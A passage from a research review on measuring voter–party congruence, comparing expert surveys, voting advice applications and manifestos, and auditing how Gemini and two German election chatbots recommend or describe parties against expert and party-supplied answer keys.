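A correlation of 1 would mean that two sources order the gaps identically and space them in proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. CHES and euandi are the closest pair on every issue, but their pooled correlation of 0.53 means that one set of scores accounts for only 28 per cent of the variation in the other. For euandi and the manifestos, the figure is 7 per cent. The differences between issues are less certain than they appear in the table, because each correlation is based on at most 60 parties. The 0.56 for redistribution, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.71.

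On redistribution, the manifesto scores are unrelated to the other two sets. The mismatch with CHES is striking because both sets use the same voters, so any error in the voter averages should make the scores more alike. However, the three sources measured slightly different things. CHES asked experts about redistributing wealth from the rich to the poor. The euandi statement was that social programmes should continue even at the cost of higher taxes. The manifesto score drew on several categories of statements, including those on social services, which parties that oppose redistribution may still promise to protect.

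All three sources agree fairly well on EU integration. One likely reason, which Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest, is that parties write more about Europe than about the economy in their programmes for European elections, so coders have more sentences to count.

The low figures for the environment may also be partly due to differences in the questions. The CHES question was whether a party would protect the environment even if that reduced economic growth, while the euandi question was whether renewable energy deserved support even if energy became more expensive. A party might back wind farms to reduce gas imports but still put growth first, so the two sources could disagree even if both were accurate.

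### What explains the gaps

Demographic differences between the voter samples seem to explain little of the disagreement. The European Election Study draws a random sample, while euandi's users chose to take part and were younger, better educated and more often male than the electorate. When Gatti reweighted these users by age, gender and education, the correlation between CHES and euandi stayed at 0.56 for redistribution and rose from 0.44 to 0.45 for immigration. Gatti also removed users who rated two parties equally highly, those who filled in another country's questionnaire, and those who finished unusually fast or slowly. None of these filters brought the sources much closer together.

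Replacing the voter survey with the European Social Survey also made little difference. With CHES party positions, the new congruence scores correlated with the original ones at between 0.81 and 0.96 on redistribution, immigration, EU integration and gender issues. Changing the source of the party positions had a much larger effect, so the disagreement comes mainly from those positions.

Gatti then used regressions to look for party features that went with larger gaps between the sources. Euandi and CHES differed more when the experts disagreed with one another. Euandi and the manifestos differed more for parties new to the euandi data. They differed somewhat less when a manifesto had more statements on the five issues, but the evidence for this was weak. Vote share made no difference. Nothing Gatti tried predicted the gap between CHES and the manifestos. The models for the other two pairs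 explained only 14 and 20 per cent of the variation, so an auditor could not use them to identify which parties a source has misplaced.

Whether a party supplied its own answers to euandi had no clear effect either. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who had 560 observations of parties compared with Gatti's 55, found that euandi and CHES were closer for parties that took part. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when they included every available euandi statement, so asking parties plausibly helps, but this is far from settled.

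### Comparing the positions themselves

Agreement appears much higher when the comparison covers only parties and leaves out voters. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues compared party positions from euandi, CHES and the Manifesto Project around the European elections of 2009, 2014 and 2019. They grouped euandi's statements into an economic left–right scale, a cultural scale and a European integration scale. Euandi and CHES correlated at about 0.75 on all three scales. Correlations with the manifestos ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 for euandi and from 0.53 to 0.66 for CHES.

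These figures are compatible with Gatti's lower ones. Suppose the true positions of parties have a variance of 4 and each source adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Two sources will then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Supporters tend to resemble their parties, so the true gaps between parties and supporters vary less, perhaps with a variance of 1. Subtracting the supporters' average removes much of the real variation but none of the error in the party's position. The gap scores will therefore correlate at only 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even if the supporters' averages are exact.

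For an audit, the agreement on raw positions is reassuring about which parties are broadly left or right, but less so about neighbouring parties, which a recommendation often has to choose between. CHES put left socialist parties much further left on economics than euandi, which placed them close to social democrats and greens. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues trace this difference to the two general statements that made up euandi's economic scale, one on social programmes and the other on cutting spending to lower taxes. Moderate and radical left parties can give the same answers to both.

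The disagreement remained when Ferreira da Silva and colleagues used the 2014 Euromanifestos, which correlated on economic left–right at only 0.37 with euandi and 0.38 with CHES. The Euromanifestos correlated at 0.79 with the Manifesto Project, which codes programmes for national elections. Two sources that share a method can agree closely with each other while both disagree with sources that use other methods. Agreement between CHES and euandi calls for the same caution, because both rely heavily on experts' judgement and may share the experts' mistakes.

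Ecker and colleagues added a third measurement, based on surveys of about 1,400 members of parliament in 2007 and 1,100 in 2009. The members placed themselves on left–right and European integration scales. Ecker and colleagues averaged these placements by party and compared them with CHES and coded manifestos, using data on 131 parties in 17 countries.

The measure of agreement is concordance, which multiplies the ordinary correlation by a penalty for shifting or compressing the scale. It suits an answer key that uses a proximity rule, which needs the right distances as well as the right order. On left–right, the members' placements had a concordance of 0.87 with the experts' and 0.36 with the manifesto scores. Their ordinary correlation with the manifesto scores was 0.63, so those scores ordered the parties fairly well but got the distances wrong. Some of the error in the distances may come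 from how manifesto scores were converted to a scale of 0 to 100, because the conversion depends on the most extreme parties in the data.

The experts' advantage nearly disappeared on European integration, where the concordance was 0.60 for experts and 0.56 for manifestos. Both sources often showed strong support for integration in parties whose members of parliament were only moderately in favour. An auditor who prefers CHES to manifestos because it did better on left–right has little reason to prefer it on European integration.

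Ecker and colleagues also examined why the sources diverged. On a 100-point left–right scale, the experts' average was about 8 points closer to the members' placements when the experts fully agreed than when they placed parties at random. The gap for manifestos was about 12 points wider when the project had interpolated a score from other elections. A manifesto's total length had no effect. This need not contradict Gatti, who counted only statements on the issues in question, since a long manifesto may contain few statements about immigration.

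The members of parliament who answer may be unrepresentative, particularly in extreme parties, and their private views can differ from what their party has promised. Ecker and colleagues therefore treat their answers as another independent source, not as the truth. They also suggest that some of the disagreement may be real. Parties write manifestos to win votes, while members answered anonymously and outside a campaign, so the manifestos and the answers could accurately record different things.

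### Why broad scales agree better than single issues

Two sources can agree closely on parties' left–right scores but disagree on single issues, partly because errors average out. Suppose scores on one statement contain as much error variance as real variance, so two sources correlate at 0.5. If each source averages four statements about the same underlying position, with independent errors, the error variance drops to a quarter and the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. *Assessing the applicability of vote advice applications for estimating party positions* found this kind of stability in the German Wahl-O-Mat of 2017, where party positions on the broad dimensions barely changed when the researchers reweighted the statements.

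Adding statements to a scale helps only if they measure the same thing. When Ferreira da Silva and colleagues used all of euandi's statements for 2014, the correlation with CHES rose from 0.68 to 0.86 on the cultural scale, but only from 0.74 to 0.75 on the economic scale. The extra economic statements included some on Eurobonds and EU austerity policy, which may divide parties differently than taxes and welfare do.

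Broad scales can also hide disagreements that matter to a voter. If one source places a party at 9 on immigration and 5 on tax, and another places it at 6 and 8, both average 7 and so agree on the party's overall position. A voter who cares mainly about immigration could still get different advice from the two.

The voter's own answers raise a similar problem. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions (2025)* estimates that 23 per cent of the variation in answers to single issue questions is random error. Most of that error disappears in Gatti's study, because each average covers at least 30 supporters, but it remains if an auditor uses one respondent's answers as a test profile. The measurement error paper also found that five-point scales generally work better than eleven-point ones, and that people with less political knowledge and interest give less reliable answers.

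### How voters and experts use a scale

Comparisons of voters and experts suffer from random error and from what political scientists call differential item functioning, which means that two people with the same opinion may choose different numbers. One cause is that voters tend to place themselves near the middle. According to Gatti, voters also tend to push parties they dislike towards the ends, and current political debates sway their answers. Experts follow politics more closely and interpret the ends of a scale more consistently.

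The standard model comes from Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling with Applications to the 1968 and 1972 Presidential Elections*. It assumes that each candidate or party has a true position, that voters perceive it with some random error, and that each voter then distorts the result when answering the survey. For voter i and party j, this can be written as

xᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢ(zⱼ + uᵢⱼ)

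Here zⱼ is the party's true position, uᵢⱼ is the perception error and xᵢⱼ is the number the voter gives. The shift aᵢ moves all the voter's answers left or right, and the stretch bᵢ spreads them out or squeezes them together. Lindstädt and colleagues allow for the same kind of shift and stretch in experts' answers, but voters also place themselves on the distorted scale.

Suppose three parties are truly at 2, 5 and 9, and a voter whose true position is 8 squeezes the scale by half around its midpoint of 5. This gives a shift of 2.5 and a stretch of 0.5, so the voter reports a position of 2.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. If expert placements of the parties are accurate, the answer key would wrongly name the party at 5, because 6.5 is closer to 5 than to 9, even though the voter's true position is closest to the party at 9.

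The voter's placements of the parties can be used to correct this. Without errors of perception, the voter would put the three parties at 3.5, 5 and 7. A line fitted to these answers and the parties' true positions recovers the shift (2.5) and the stretch (0.5), so the voter's true position is (6.5 − 2.5)/0.5 = 8. In practice nobody knows the parties' true positions, so the method estimates them together with every voter's shift and stretch, choosing the values that minimize the squared errors. Each voter has to place at least three parties, because a line fits any two points exactly.

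*Common Left-Right Scale for Voters and Parties in Europe* combined this approach with a related technique and applied them to the 2009 European Election Study. The corrected party positions correlated highly with expert surveys, and in the United Kingdom the corrected scale also predicted votes better. But surveys seldom ask voters to place parties on anything more specific than left–right, so Kurella and Rapp (2024), in *Combining voter preferences with party position estimates*, propose a simpler rescaling for expert and manifesto positions. They report that it improves the match with voters' scales.

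Neither correction helps if people disagree about what the scale measures. *Comparative Meaning of Political Space* separates distortions caused by measurement from real differences in how ideology relates to particular issues. If "left" mainly means higher taxes in one country and secular schools in another, shifting and stretching the numbers will not make them comparable.

Scale use can also affect congruence scores directly. Suppose a party and all its supporters are truly at 0.9, but the supporters report 0.7 because they avoid the end of the scale. If experts place the party accurately, the score is 0.2, and the party seems more extreme than its voters. The same can happen in a VAA if voters avoid the strongest answer and the party does not.

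### The wording of a statement

Even when both sides respond to the same statement, someone has to choose how to phrase it. Bruinsma (2023), in *Measuring Congruence Between Voters and Parties in Online Surveys*, tested the effect of phrasing with a VAA for the 2017 Dutch election. Each user received one of two versions at random, and 2,674 users remained after data cleaning. Thirteen of the 25 statements were the same in both versions, and the other twelve were reversed. For example, one group read that mortgage relief had to be abolished, and the other that it had to be maintained. Bruinsma then aligned the direction of the answers and compared them.

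The average answer changed significantly for six of the twelve reversed statements, but never by more than 0.29 on a five-point scale. The effect on matches was much larger. For each statement, Bruinsma calculated how often each party was a user's best match. GroenLinks's share of best matches fell by almost 19 percentage points when the mortgage statement changed from "abolished" to "maintained", although the average answer hardly changed. The far-right PVV's share fell by 34 points when the statement was about remaining in the European Union instead of leaving it.

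A small change in the average can have this effect because matching depends on the exact option a user picks. If some users move from "agree" to "completely agree" and as many others move the opposite way, the average stays the same, but the closest party can change for all of them.

These swings probably overstate how much wording would change the advice from a full questionnaire, where each statement counts for little. Two of the thirteen unchanged statements also showed significant differences between the groups, of 0.12 and 0.13, so the smallest wording effects may be due to chance. Bruinsma also reversed the parties' positions arithmetically instead of recoding them for the new wording. Still, the experiment shows that wording alone can change congruence, so it is risky to treat the different questions in CHES and euandi as interchangeable.

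### Choosing a source without a benchmark

Gatti states that no "objective, drawbacks-free benchmark" exists, and therefore does not present the comparison as a test of which source is valid. A correlation of 0.27 on the environment shows that CHES and euandi cannot both accurately measure the same gap. It doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is, since they may measure different gaps.

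An auditor still has to choose a source. The evidence favours experts over manifestos for general left–right positions, while VAA positions are better when a voter's views concern specific policies. A key for redistribution built from Euromanifestos would be hard to defend without support from another source. The choice of source matters less for EU integration, at least for the broad pattern across parties.

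An auditor can't tell from these correlations how often the recommended party would change, because Gatti, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, and Ecker and colleagues all compared parties' scores without matching individual voters to parties. Two close competitors could be in the wrong order even when the correlation is high. A voter whose views are close to one party and far from the rest might still get the same recommendation when the correlation is low.

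An auditor can test this directly by building the key twice, with the same voters and matching rule but different party positions. If the key built from CHES ranks one party first and the key built from euandi ranks another first, both parties belong in the defensible set unless the auditor has a specific reason to distrust one of the placements. Agreement between the two keys is better evidence than either alone, but it is weaker than it looks because both depend heavily on experts.

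Data for such a check now exist for the 2024 European elections. *Studying Party Voter Congruence in the European Elections 2024* (Thomeczek, Wurthmann and Stecker 2025) provides the answers of more than 40,000 German users of the VAA Europartycheck, the parties' positions on the same statements, and party positions from an expert survey. It also includes weights and a smaller sample of 2,000 users, selected by quotas to resemble the electorate more closely.

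## Germany, 2025: Gemini's advice checked against an expert survey

Atkinson and Saproza studied how often a chatbot recommends the wrong party to voters, using the German federal election of February 2025. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the views of 6,022 real voters, asked it to name a party for each, and compared its choices with an answer key built from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES).

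The voters came from the German Longitudinal Election Study, which surveyed 7,337 people after the election. Atkinson and Saproza kept those who said they had voted, because they also wanted to compare the advice with how people voted. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on tax, immigration and climate, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. In the version Gemini received, 11 means lower taxes and fewer social services on the first issue, the strictest rules on the second, and putting economic growth ahead of fighting climate change on the third.

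Gemini received these numbers in tables of 20 voters, along with the wording of the questions, and filled in the party each voter should support. The prompt did not include a list of the parties, their positions or a method for matching them with voters. Gemini's instructions were to write only one party name per voter, so it could not explain a choice or report a tie.

The key applies the weighted city-block rule to the same answers, using CHES 2024 positions for seven parties. The parties on the right are the CDU (which campaigns jointly with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU), the market-liberal FDP and the far-right AfD. Those on the left are the social democratic SPD, the Greens and the socialist Die Linke. The new party BSW is left-wing on economics but not on culture, so it doesn't fit neatly in either group. The experts had finished by 20 November 2024, according to Rovny and colleagues,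 so the key does not cover the last three months before the vote. Gemini's advice may have had a similar gap, because a model's answers are unlikely to reflect promises made after its training data end unless the user asks it to search the web.

### Congruence gained and congruence missed

Atkinson and Saproza score the advice in two ways. Congruence gained is the congruence of the party Gemini names minus that of the party the person voted for. Congruence missed is the congruence of the best available party minus that of the party Gemini names.

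A hypothetical voter has a position of 6 on tax, 9 on immigration and 7 on climate, and rates the importance of these issues at 3, 4 and 3. The voter chose party X, Gemini recommends party Y, and the best match is party Z.

| Party | Position (tax, immigration, climate) | Weighted disagreement | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, the actual vote | (3, 5, 4) | 3·3 + 4·4 + 3·3 = 34 | −34 |
| Y, Gemini's advice | (8, 10, 9) | 3·2 + 4·1 + 3·2 = 16 | −16 |
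| Z, the best match | (7, 7, 8) | 3·1 + 4·2 + 3·1 = 14 | −14 |

By following the advice, the voter gains −16 − (−34) = 18 over their vote and falls −14 − (−16) = 2 short of the best match, Z, out of a total difference of 20 between the vote and Z. The recommendation is therefore a mistake according to the key, even though it is a large improvement on the vote.

### What Gemini recommended

Gemini's recommendation matched the key for 68 per cent of the voters. Following it would have raised congruence for just over half of all voters and lowered it for just over 12 per cent. The remaining third or so had already voted for the recommended party. The average gain in congruence was 7.84, about what a voter would get from a party 1.5 points closer on an issue of maximum importance.

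Gemini's differences from the key favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of the voters, while the key recommended it to 19 per cent (the paper's conclusion says 20). The ten-point difference is about 600 people in this sample. Gemini recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the key, and hardly ever recommended BSW.

Only 15 per cent of the respondents said they had voted for the AfD, about half of Gemini's 29 per cent but also less than the 20.8 per cent the party won (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, 2025). The sample therefore either contains too few AfD voters or includes some who did not admit to it. Atkinson and Saproza point out that reluctance to admit an AfD vote can't explain the difference between Gemini and the key, since neither used the reported vote.

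Because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time, the researchers ran the whole exercise again. Gemini named the same party as before for 85 per cent of the voters and agreed with the key for 67 per cent. Each party's share of the recommendations was practically identical in the two runs. Random variation cannot account for this much disagreement with the key. If Gemini named the key's party at least half the time for every voter, it would disagree with the key no more often than its two runs disagreed with each other, which was 15 per cent of the time. It disagreed with the key 33 per cent of the time, so for a good many voters it must usually name a different party.

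That party was usually on the same side of politics. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the key had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and most of those matched with Die Linke got the SPD. There were two exceptions. Gemini recommended the CDU/CSU to a significant number of people whom the key had matched with the SPD, and the AfD to a sizeable fraction of the few matched with the BSW.

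### Less interested and less educated voters

Voters with little interest in politics or little formal education gained more from the advice. Atkinson and Saproza controlled for age, gender, class and the party people had voted for. The predicted gain was 43 per cent higher at the lowest level of political interest than at the highest, and 32 per cent higher at the lowest level of education than at the highest. They see this as an advantage over voting advice applications (VAAs), which mostly reach educated people who are already interested in politics.

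Less interested and less educated people gained more because they had voted for parties further from their stated views, not because Gemini gave them better advice. Congruence missed did not vary significantly with interest or education, so the recommendations were about equally close to the key across these groups.

Some of that distance may come from errors in the survey answers, because people with less political interest answer less reliably. Suppose someone who wants strict immigration rules, and votes accordingly, carelessly ticks 4 on the immigration scale. Their vote then looks like a poor match, but Gemini's advice still looks good because it is based on the same 4 that the congruence formula uses. Random errors therefore inflate the gain, especially for people whose answers contain the most errors. Researchers could remove this effect by interviewing the same people twice, basing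 Gemini's advice on the first set of answers and scoring it against the second.

People who had voted for BSW and Die Linke gained the most, about ten points more than CDU/CSU voters. Gemini almost never recommended either party, so their gains would have come from switching parties. Whether another party would represent them better depends partly on issues the three questions leave out, such as taxing the rich or sending weapons to Ukraine.

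### From extra recommendations to bias

Gemini's advice was biased towards the AfD when measured against this key. The bias was large and appeared again in the second run. But if the key is wrong, the bias doesn't show that the advice was unwarranted.

CHES positions determine both which party is best for a voter and how much congruence the voter loses with any other party. Congruence missed is therefore always zero for the key, and Gemini can equal the key but never beat it, even when the experts are wrong. In the invented example, suppose the experts put party Z at 7 on immigration but it really belongs at 6. Z's congruence with the voter is then −(3 + 12 + 3) = −18, which makes Y the best match at −16. Gemini would be right to recommend Y, but its congruence missed would still be scored as 2.

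Atkinson and Saproza call Gemini's departures from the key mistakes only if the key is taken as the gold standard. They chose CHES because congruence scores based on it correlate positively with those from VAAs, but the correlations Gatti found were only moderate, and weakest for the environment. Atkinson and Saproza go a little too far in concluding that Gemini can broadly replicate a VAA such as Wahl-O-Mat, because they compared Gemini with a three-issue formula and not with Wahl-O-Mat.

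The figure of 32 per cent also counts every miss equally. A miss of 2 points, as in the example, counts as much as a miss of 30, although the voter in the first case may have two parties in the defensible set. A better count would treat Gemini's advice as wrong only if the party it names is outside that set. This might lower the figure considerably, but it would not remove the AfD's advantage unless most of the party's extra recommendations were near-ties.

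A small error in a party's position can affect many voters in the same direction. Sampling error on the key's 19 per cent is only about half a point, but that assumes the party positions are exact. Suppose two right-wing parties differ only on immigration, with one at 8.0 and the other at 10.2. The midpoint is 9.1, so voters who answered 10 or 11 get the stricter party. If the milder party is really at 7.6, the midpoint drops to 8.9, and everyone who answered 9 gets the stricter party too. In practice the other two issues make the cutoff less sharp, but an error of a few tenths could still change a party's share noticeably.

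The restriction to three issues is a weaker objection than it seems, because Gemini's recommendations and the key's were based on the same answers. The missing issues could still make the recommendations differ if Gemini guessed the voter's views on them. Someone who wants strict immigration rules and puts growth before climate may resemble AfD supporters on other subjects too, and nothing in the prompt told Gemini to ignore this. The guess might often be correct, but advice based on it would not follow from what the voter said.

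Atkinson and Saproza caution that the result may not apply more widely, because people rarely describe their politics in numbers and a chatbot may draw on earlier conversations with the same user. More information about a voter, on policy or anything else, could change the advice. They tested only Gemini and suggest repeating the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

### What could cause the difference

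Atkinson and Saproza say they cannot be certain why Gemini recommended the AfD so often. They suggest that it may have used different party positions, weights or matching rules, or that it may have been exposed to more text about the AfD.

Several of these causes would produce the same advice for the invented voter. Gemini would name Y instead of Z if it used the key's formula but placed Z at 6 on immigration. It would also name Y if it had every position right but doubled the weight of immigration, since the voter's disagreement would then be 20 with Y and 22 with Z. A directional rule with 6 as the neutral point would also favor Y, which would score higher than Z, 57 to 18.

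Gemini moved people to the right, from Die Linke to the SPD, from the SPD to the CDU/CSU, and from the CDU/CSU and FDP to the AfD. This would happen if Gemini placed all the parties further left than the experts do, or if it interpreted the voters' answers as further right than they were. The scale might also contribute. The middle of a scale from 1 to 11 is 6, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so if Gemini treated the scale as 1 to 10, it would place a voter at 6 slightly right of center.

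There is some evidence that models order parties correctly but place them too far to one side. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) used three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score the sentences of manifestos for the 2024 European election. For the 25 parties that could be compared with CHES, the models ordered the parties much as the experts did but placed them consistently greener. If Gemini 3 Flash also places the German parties too green, voters will seem more pro-growth relative to them, and it will more often recommend a party that puts growth first. However, Corti and Siraj attribute the gap to the difference between what manifestos promise and what parties do, so a model answering from its training alone may not reproduce it.

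The other explanations fit less well on their own. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may see the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. That would explain why the CDU/CSU loses people to the AfD, and perhaps why it gains some from the SPD. It would not explain why Die Linke loses people to the SPD. A directional rule favours parties far from the centre, so it could increase the AfD's share, but it should also have favoured Die Linke over the SPD. Extra weight on immigration would help explain why some BSW matches went to the AfD, because the two parties are much closer on immigration than on economics. Several of these causes may contribute together.

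Media coverage probably explains the shortage of recommendations for Die Linke and BSW better than it explains the surplus for the AfD. Many of the extra AfD recommendations came at the expense of the CDU/CSU, which is also well known. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does report that models predict the European Parliament votes of some far-right groups more accurately than those of far-left ones. GPT-4o scored 86 per cent for the far-right ID group and 75 per cent for the far-left GUE/NGL. The paper suggests that far-right rhetoric may be more uniform and so easier to model, but that would not justify recommending a far-right party to more people.

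Gemini's political leaning is an unlikely cause if it resembles that of earlier models. When Chen and colleagues had models vote on Spanish parliamentary initiatives, the models came closest to the centre-left PSOE and the Catalan parties ERC and Junts, and were clearly separate from the conservative PP and the far-right Vox. A model with similar opinions that steered voters towards parties sharing them would have recommended the AfD too rarely.

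### Checks that would separate the causes

Anyone repeating the experiment should first check the data Gemini receives. Atkinson and Saproza reversed the original survey's numbering of the tax answers, and the prompt describes the reversed scale, so the uploaded tables have to use it too. The tables should also leave out the party each person voted for. Atkinson and Saproza state that Gemini saw only policy preferences and priorities, but they list the party vote among the columns they kept when preparing the data. Reversing all three scales, with matching labels, would then show whether Gemini misreads high numbers, and sending voters one at a time would show whether the other 19 in a table affect the answer.

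The next step is to ask Gemini to place each party on the three scales. Its accuracy may well be uneven. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier tests in which chatbots did poorly at reproducing German parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested models on 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties. Among European models, the median accuracy was about 59 per cent for medium-sized and large models and 31 per cent for small ones. Gemini is presumably more accurate on the seven main parties than on the dozens of small ones, but this needs testing.

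Models may find it easier to compare two parties than to give one a number. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a method from Di Leo and colleagues (2025), who gave a model the names of two parties at a time and asked which was further right. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a scale. It gives each party a score θ and assumes that the model picks party i over party j with probability

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

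Seven parties make 21 pairs, so three issues would take 63 questions. But if Gemini always says that the AfD is stricter on immigration than every other party, the best-fitting score for the AfD is infinite. The comparisons then show that the AfD is the strictest party but not by how much. A proximity rule depends on that distance, so it would be sensible to ask Gemini for numbers as well.

With those numbers, the auditor can rerun the city-block formula with Gemini's positions in place of the CHES ones. If the recalculated key also recommends the AfD to about 29 per cent of the voters, and mostly to the same people as Gemini did, misplacement is enough to explain the difference. If it still recommends the party to about 19 per cent, something else probably explains the difference. The check isn't conclusive, because the positions Gemini gives when asked may differ from those that influence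 its advice.

Supplying information in the prompt is another way to test the same idea. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026), giving models the coded values for Japanese and South Korean parties raised correct placements from 22.4 to 95.6 per cent. For the German voters, an auditor could add one piece of information at a time and see when the extra AfD recommendations disappear.

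| Added to the prompt, one after another | Likely cause if the extra AfD recommendations then disappear |
|---|---|
| The list of seven parties | Gemini had overlooked some of them |
| Their CHES positions | Gemini had placed the parties differently |
| Letters in place of party names | Gemini had associated certain voters with certain names |
| An instruction to use the stated importance ratings as weights | Gemini had weighted the issues differently |
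| The city-block formula | Gemini had followed another rule |

The order matters because a table of numbers may lead Gemini to calculate distances instead of relying on a general impression. If the extra recommendations disappear once the positions are in the prompt, the change of method could be the cause. Agreement with the recalculated key would make misplacement the more likely explanation.

Invented voters can test the matching rule more directly. Suppose the prompt gives the positions of two unnamed parties, one at 7 on every issue and the other at 11, and the voter is at 7 on all three issues and rates them equally important. A proximity rule picks the party at 7, which agrees with the voter on everything. A directional rule with a neutral point of 6 picks the party at 11, because each issue contributes 1 × 5 for that party and 1 × 1 for the other. To test the weights, the auditor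 can keep a voter's positions fixed and change only the importance of immigration from 1 to 5. Every issue counts in the key, since even "not important at all" has a weight of 1. Gemini might reasonably drop such an issue, and this test would reveal that.

The recommendations Atkinson and Saproza already have could also support a statistical test. One could model the appeal of party j to Gemini as

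Uⱼ = aⱼ − Σ bₖ·wₖ·|xₖ − zⱼₖ|

Here x, z and w are the voter's position, the party's position and the stated importance on issue k. The estimate of bₖ shows how much extra weight Gemini gives that issue beyond what the voter asked for, and aⱼ shows how much it favours party j regardless of the distance between voter and party. A high bₖ for immigration would suggest that Gemini gives that issue extra weight. A high aⱼ for the AfD would mean that Gemini recommends the party more than its positions can explain. But if the CHES positions in the formula differ from where Gemini places the parties, the difference will distort both estimates, so it would be best to fit the model with Gemini's own placements as well.

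These checks all test Gemini, but the key needs testing too. Resampling the experts' individual answers would give a range for the AfD's share rather than the single figure of 19 per cent. If the share stayed between 16 and 23 per cent in nearly all the resamples, expert disagreement could not explain Gemini's 29 per cent, but the evidence of bias would be weak if the share often reached 28 or 29.

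Because the experts may share mistakes, the auditor should also build the key from another source, and Germany has several. Biskamp's *Die wirtschafts- und sozialpolitische Positionierung der AfD* compares the parties' economic positions using a close reading of AfD programmes, coded manifestos, Wahl-O-Mat answers, CHES and voters' own placements of the parties. All of these sources place the CDU/CSU, FDP and AfD on the market-liberal side and the other four parties on the opposite side. They differ more on the order of the parties on the right. CHES puts the AfD about level with the FDP and well to the right of the CDU, while in a broad selection of Wahl-O-Mat statements the AfD is slightly less market-liberal than either. This difference matters because most of Gemini's extra AfD recommendations came from the CDU/CSU and the FDP.

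Voters' placements would be particularly useful as a second key for tax, because respondents in the German Longitudinal Election Study place both themselves and the parties on the same tax question. Voters as a whole put the AfD even closer to the low-tax end than the experts do. For immigration and climate, the auditor could use GEPARTEE, the expert survey in the dataset from Thomeczek and colleagues, which has eleven-point scales for immigration and for the environment against growth. Its economic scale is less suitable because it covers state intervention in general, not taxes and services. If the AfD's share stayed near 19 per cent under these keys as well, the experts' placements would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

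## Germany, 2025: chatbots checked against the parties' own answers

Atkinson and Saproza relied on experts' placement of the parties when they found that Gemini recommended the AfD too often. A party can dispute that placement much more easily than an answer key made from its own answers. Wahl-O-Mat has collected parties' answers since 2002, and researchers have used them to test both general chatbots and AI tools built for voters.

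### How parties answer Wahl-O-Mat

The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) runs Wahl-O-Mat. *In use millions of times*, an account by 3pc, the firm that designed the tool, describes the procedure. About three months before an election, 20 to 25 young voters meet in workshops and write 80 to 100 statements with help from experts. The parties answer each statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Political scientists check the answers and ask a party to revise any that seem inconsistent. The team then chooses 38 statements that cover a broad range of topics and divide the parties.

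For the federal election of February 2025, all 29 parties with a registered list answered and gave reasons, according to *Bundestag election* (2025). The agency can question an answer, but the party makes the final decision. The answers and reasons come only from the parties, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025). Under the Kieskompas procedure, by contrast, experts can overrule a party.

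### What one wrong answer can change

Users respond to the same 38 statements and may skip some or give them double weight. For each statement, a party earns 2 points if its answer matches the user's, 1 if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if they are on opposite sides. Double weighting doubles the points, and skipped statements don't count. A party's score is its points as a percentage of the maximum, which ranks parties in the same order as city-block distance would.

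In a worked example from bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a user skips two statements and gives seven others double weight. The maximum is therefore 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86 points. Four invented parties earn 54, 49, 34 and 29.

If a chatbot has the leading party's answer to one statement backwards, the party loses at most 2 points, or 4 if the user doubled the statement, and still leads by 50 to 49. An error in the runner-up's favour would raise it to 53 at most, still below the leader's 54. No single wrong answer can therefore change the recommendation. Two wrong answers can change it if the chatbot reverses both parties' answers to the same doubled statement, because the leader may then drop to 50 while the runner-up rises to 53.

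With a lead of only one point, a single reversed answer could be enough, but then both parties belong in the defensible set anyway.

### Two AI tools for voters

Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE are chatbots advertised as giving neutral information about German parties. Both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches the parties' manifestos for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Wahl.Chat ran on an OpenAI model and could also search the web, while WAHLWEISE used Meta's Llama.

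In *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) compared both tools with Wahl-O-Mat just before the 2025 election. They asked each tool for the positions of the SPD, the Greens, the FDP, the CDU/CSU and the AfD on all 38 statements. They asked each question twice, once with "neutral" as an option and once asking only whether the party agreed or not. This gave 5 × 38 × 2 = 380 cases per tool.

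Wahl.Chat deviated from the party's own answer in 25 per cent of cases, or about 95. It reversed the party's position in only 21 of these (5.5 per cent of all cases). In the rest, either the party or the tool was neutral and the other was not. Some of these mismatches shouldn't count against the tool, because the yes-or-no question left no room for a neutral answer even if the party had given one. But this can't explain most of them, since they were almost as common when "neutral" was an option (18 per cent of cases, against 21 per cent when it wasn't).

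In one reversal, the FDP agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred that the party might be opposed. It had found passages saying that the FDP favoured climate-friendly heating and openness to different technologies. The passages may well have been accurate, but openness to different technologies is at least as good a reason to allow gas boilers as to ban them. Wahl.Chat also said the AfD opposed facial recognition at railway stations under one wording of the question and supported it under the other.

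WAHLWEISE deviated from the parties' own answers in 54 per cent of cases. Random choice among the three answers would deviate in 67 per cent on average, so the tool was not much better than guessing. However, Dormuth and colleagues counted refusals, and replies that cited a lack of context, as neutral answers. For example, the tool's filter blocked the statement on abortion for every party, and each refusal counted as a deviation unless the party was neutral. The rate therefore mixes false information with missing information, which would mislead a voter much less.

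Some of the errors were clearly false information. The SPD supported continued military aid to Ukraine in both Wahl-O-Mat and its manifesto, yet WAHLWEISE reported no clear position under one wording and disagreement under the other. Removing the neutral option from the question changed the tool's answer from "agree" or "neutral" to "disagree" for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement.

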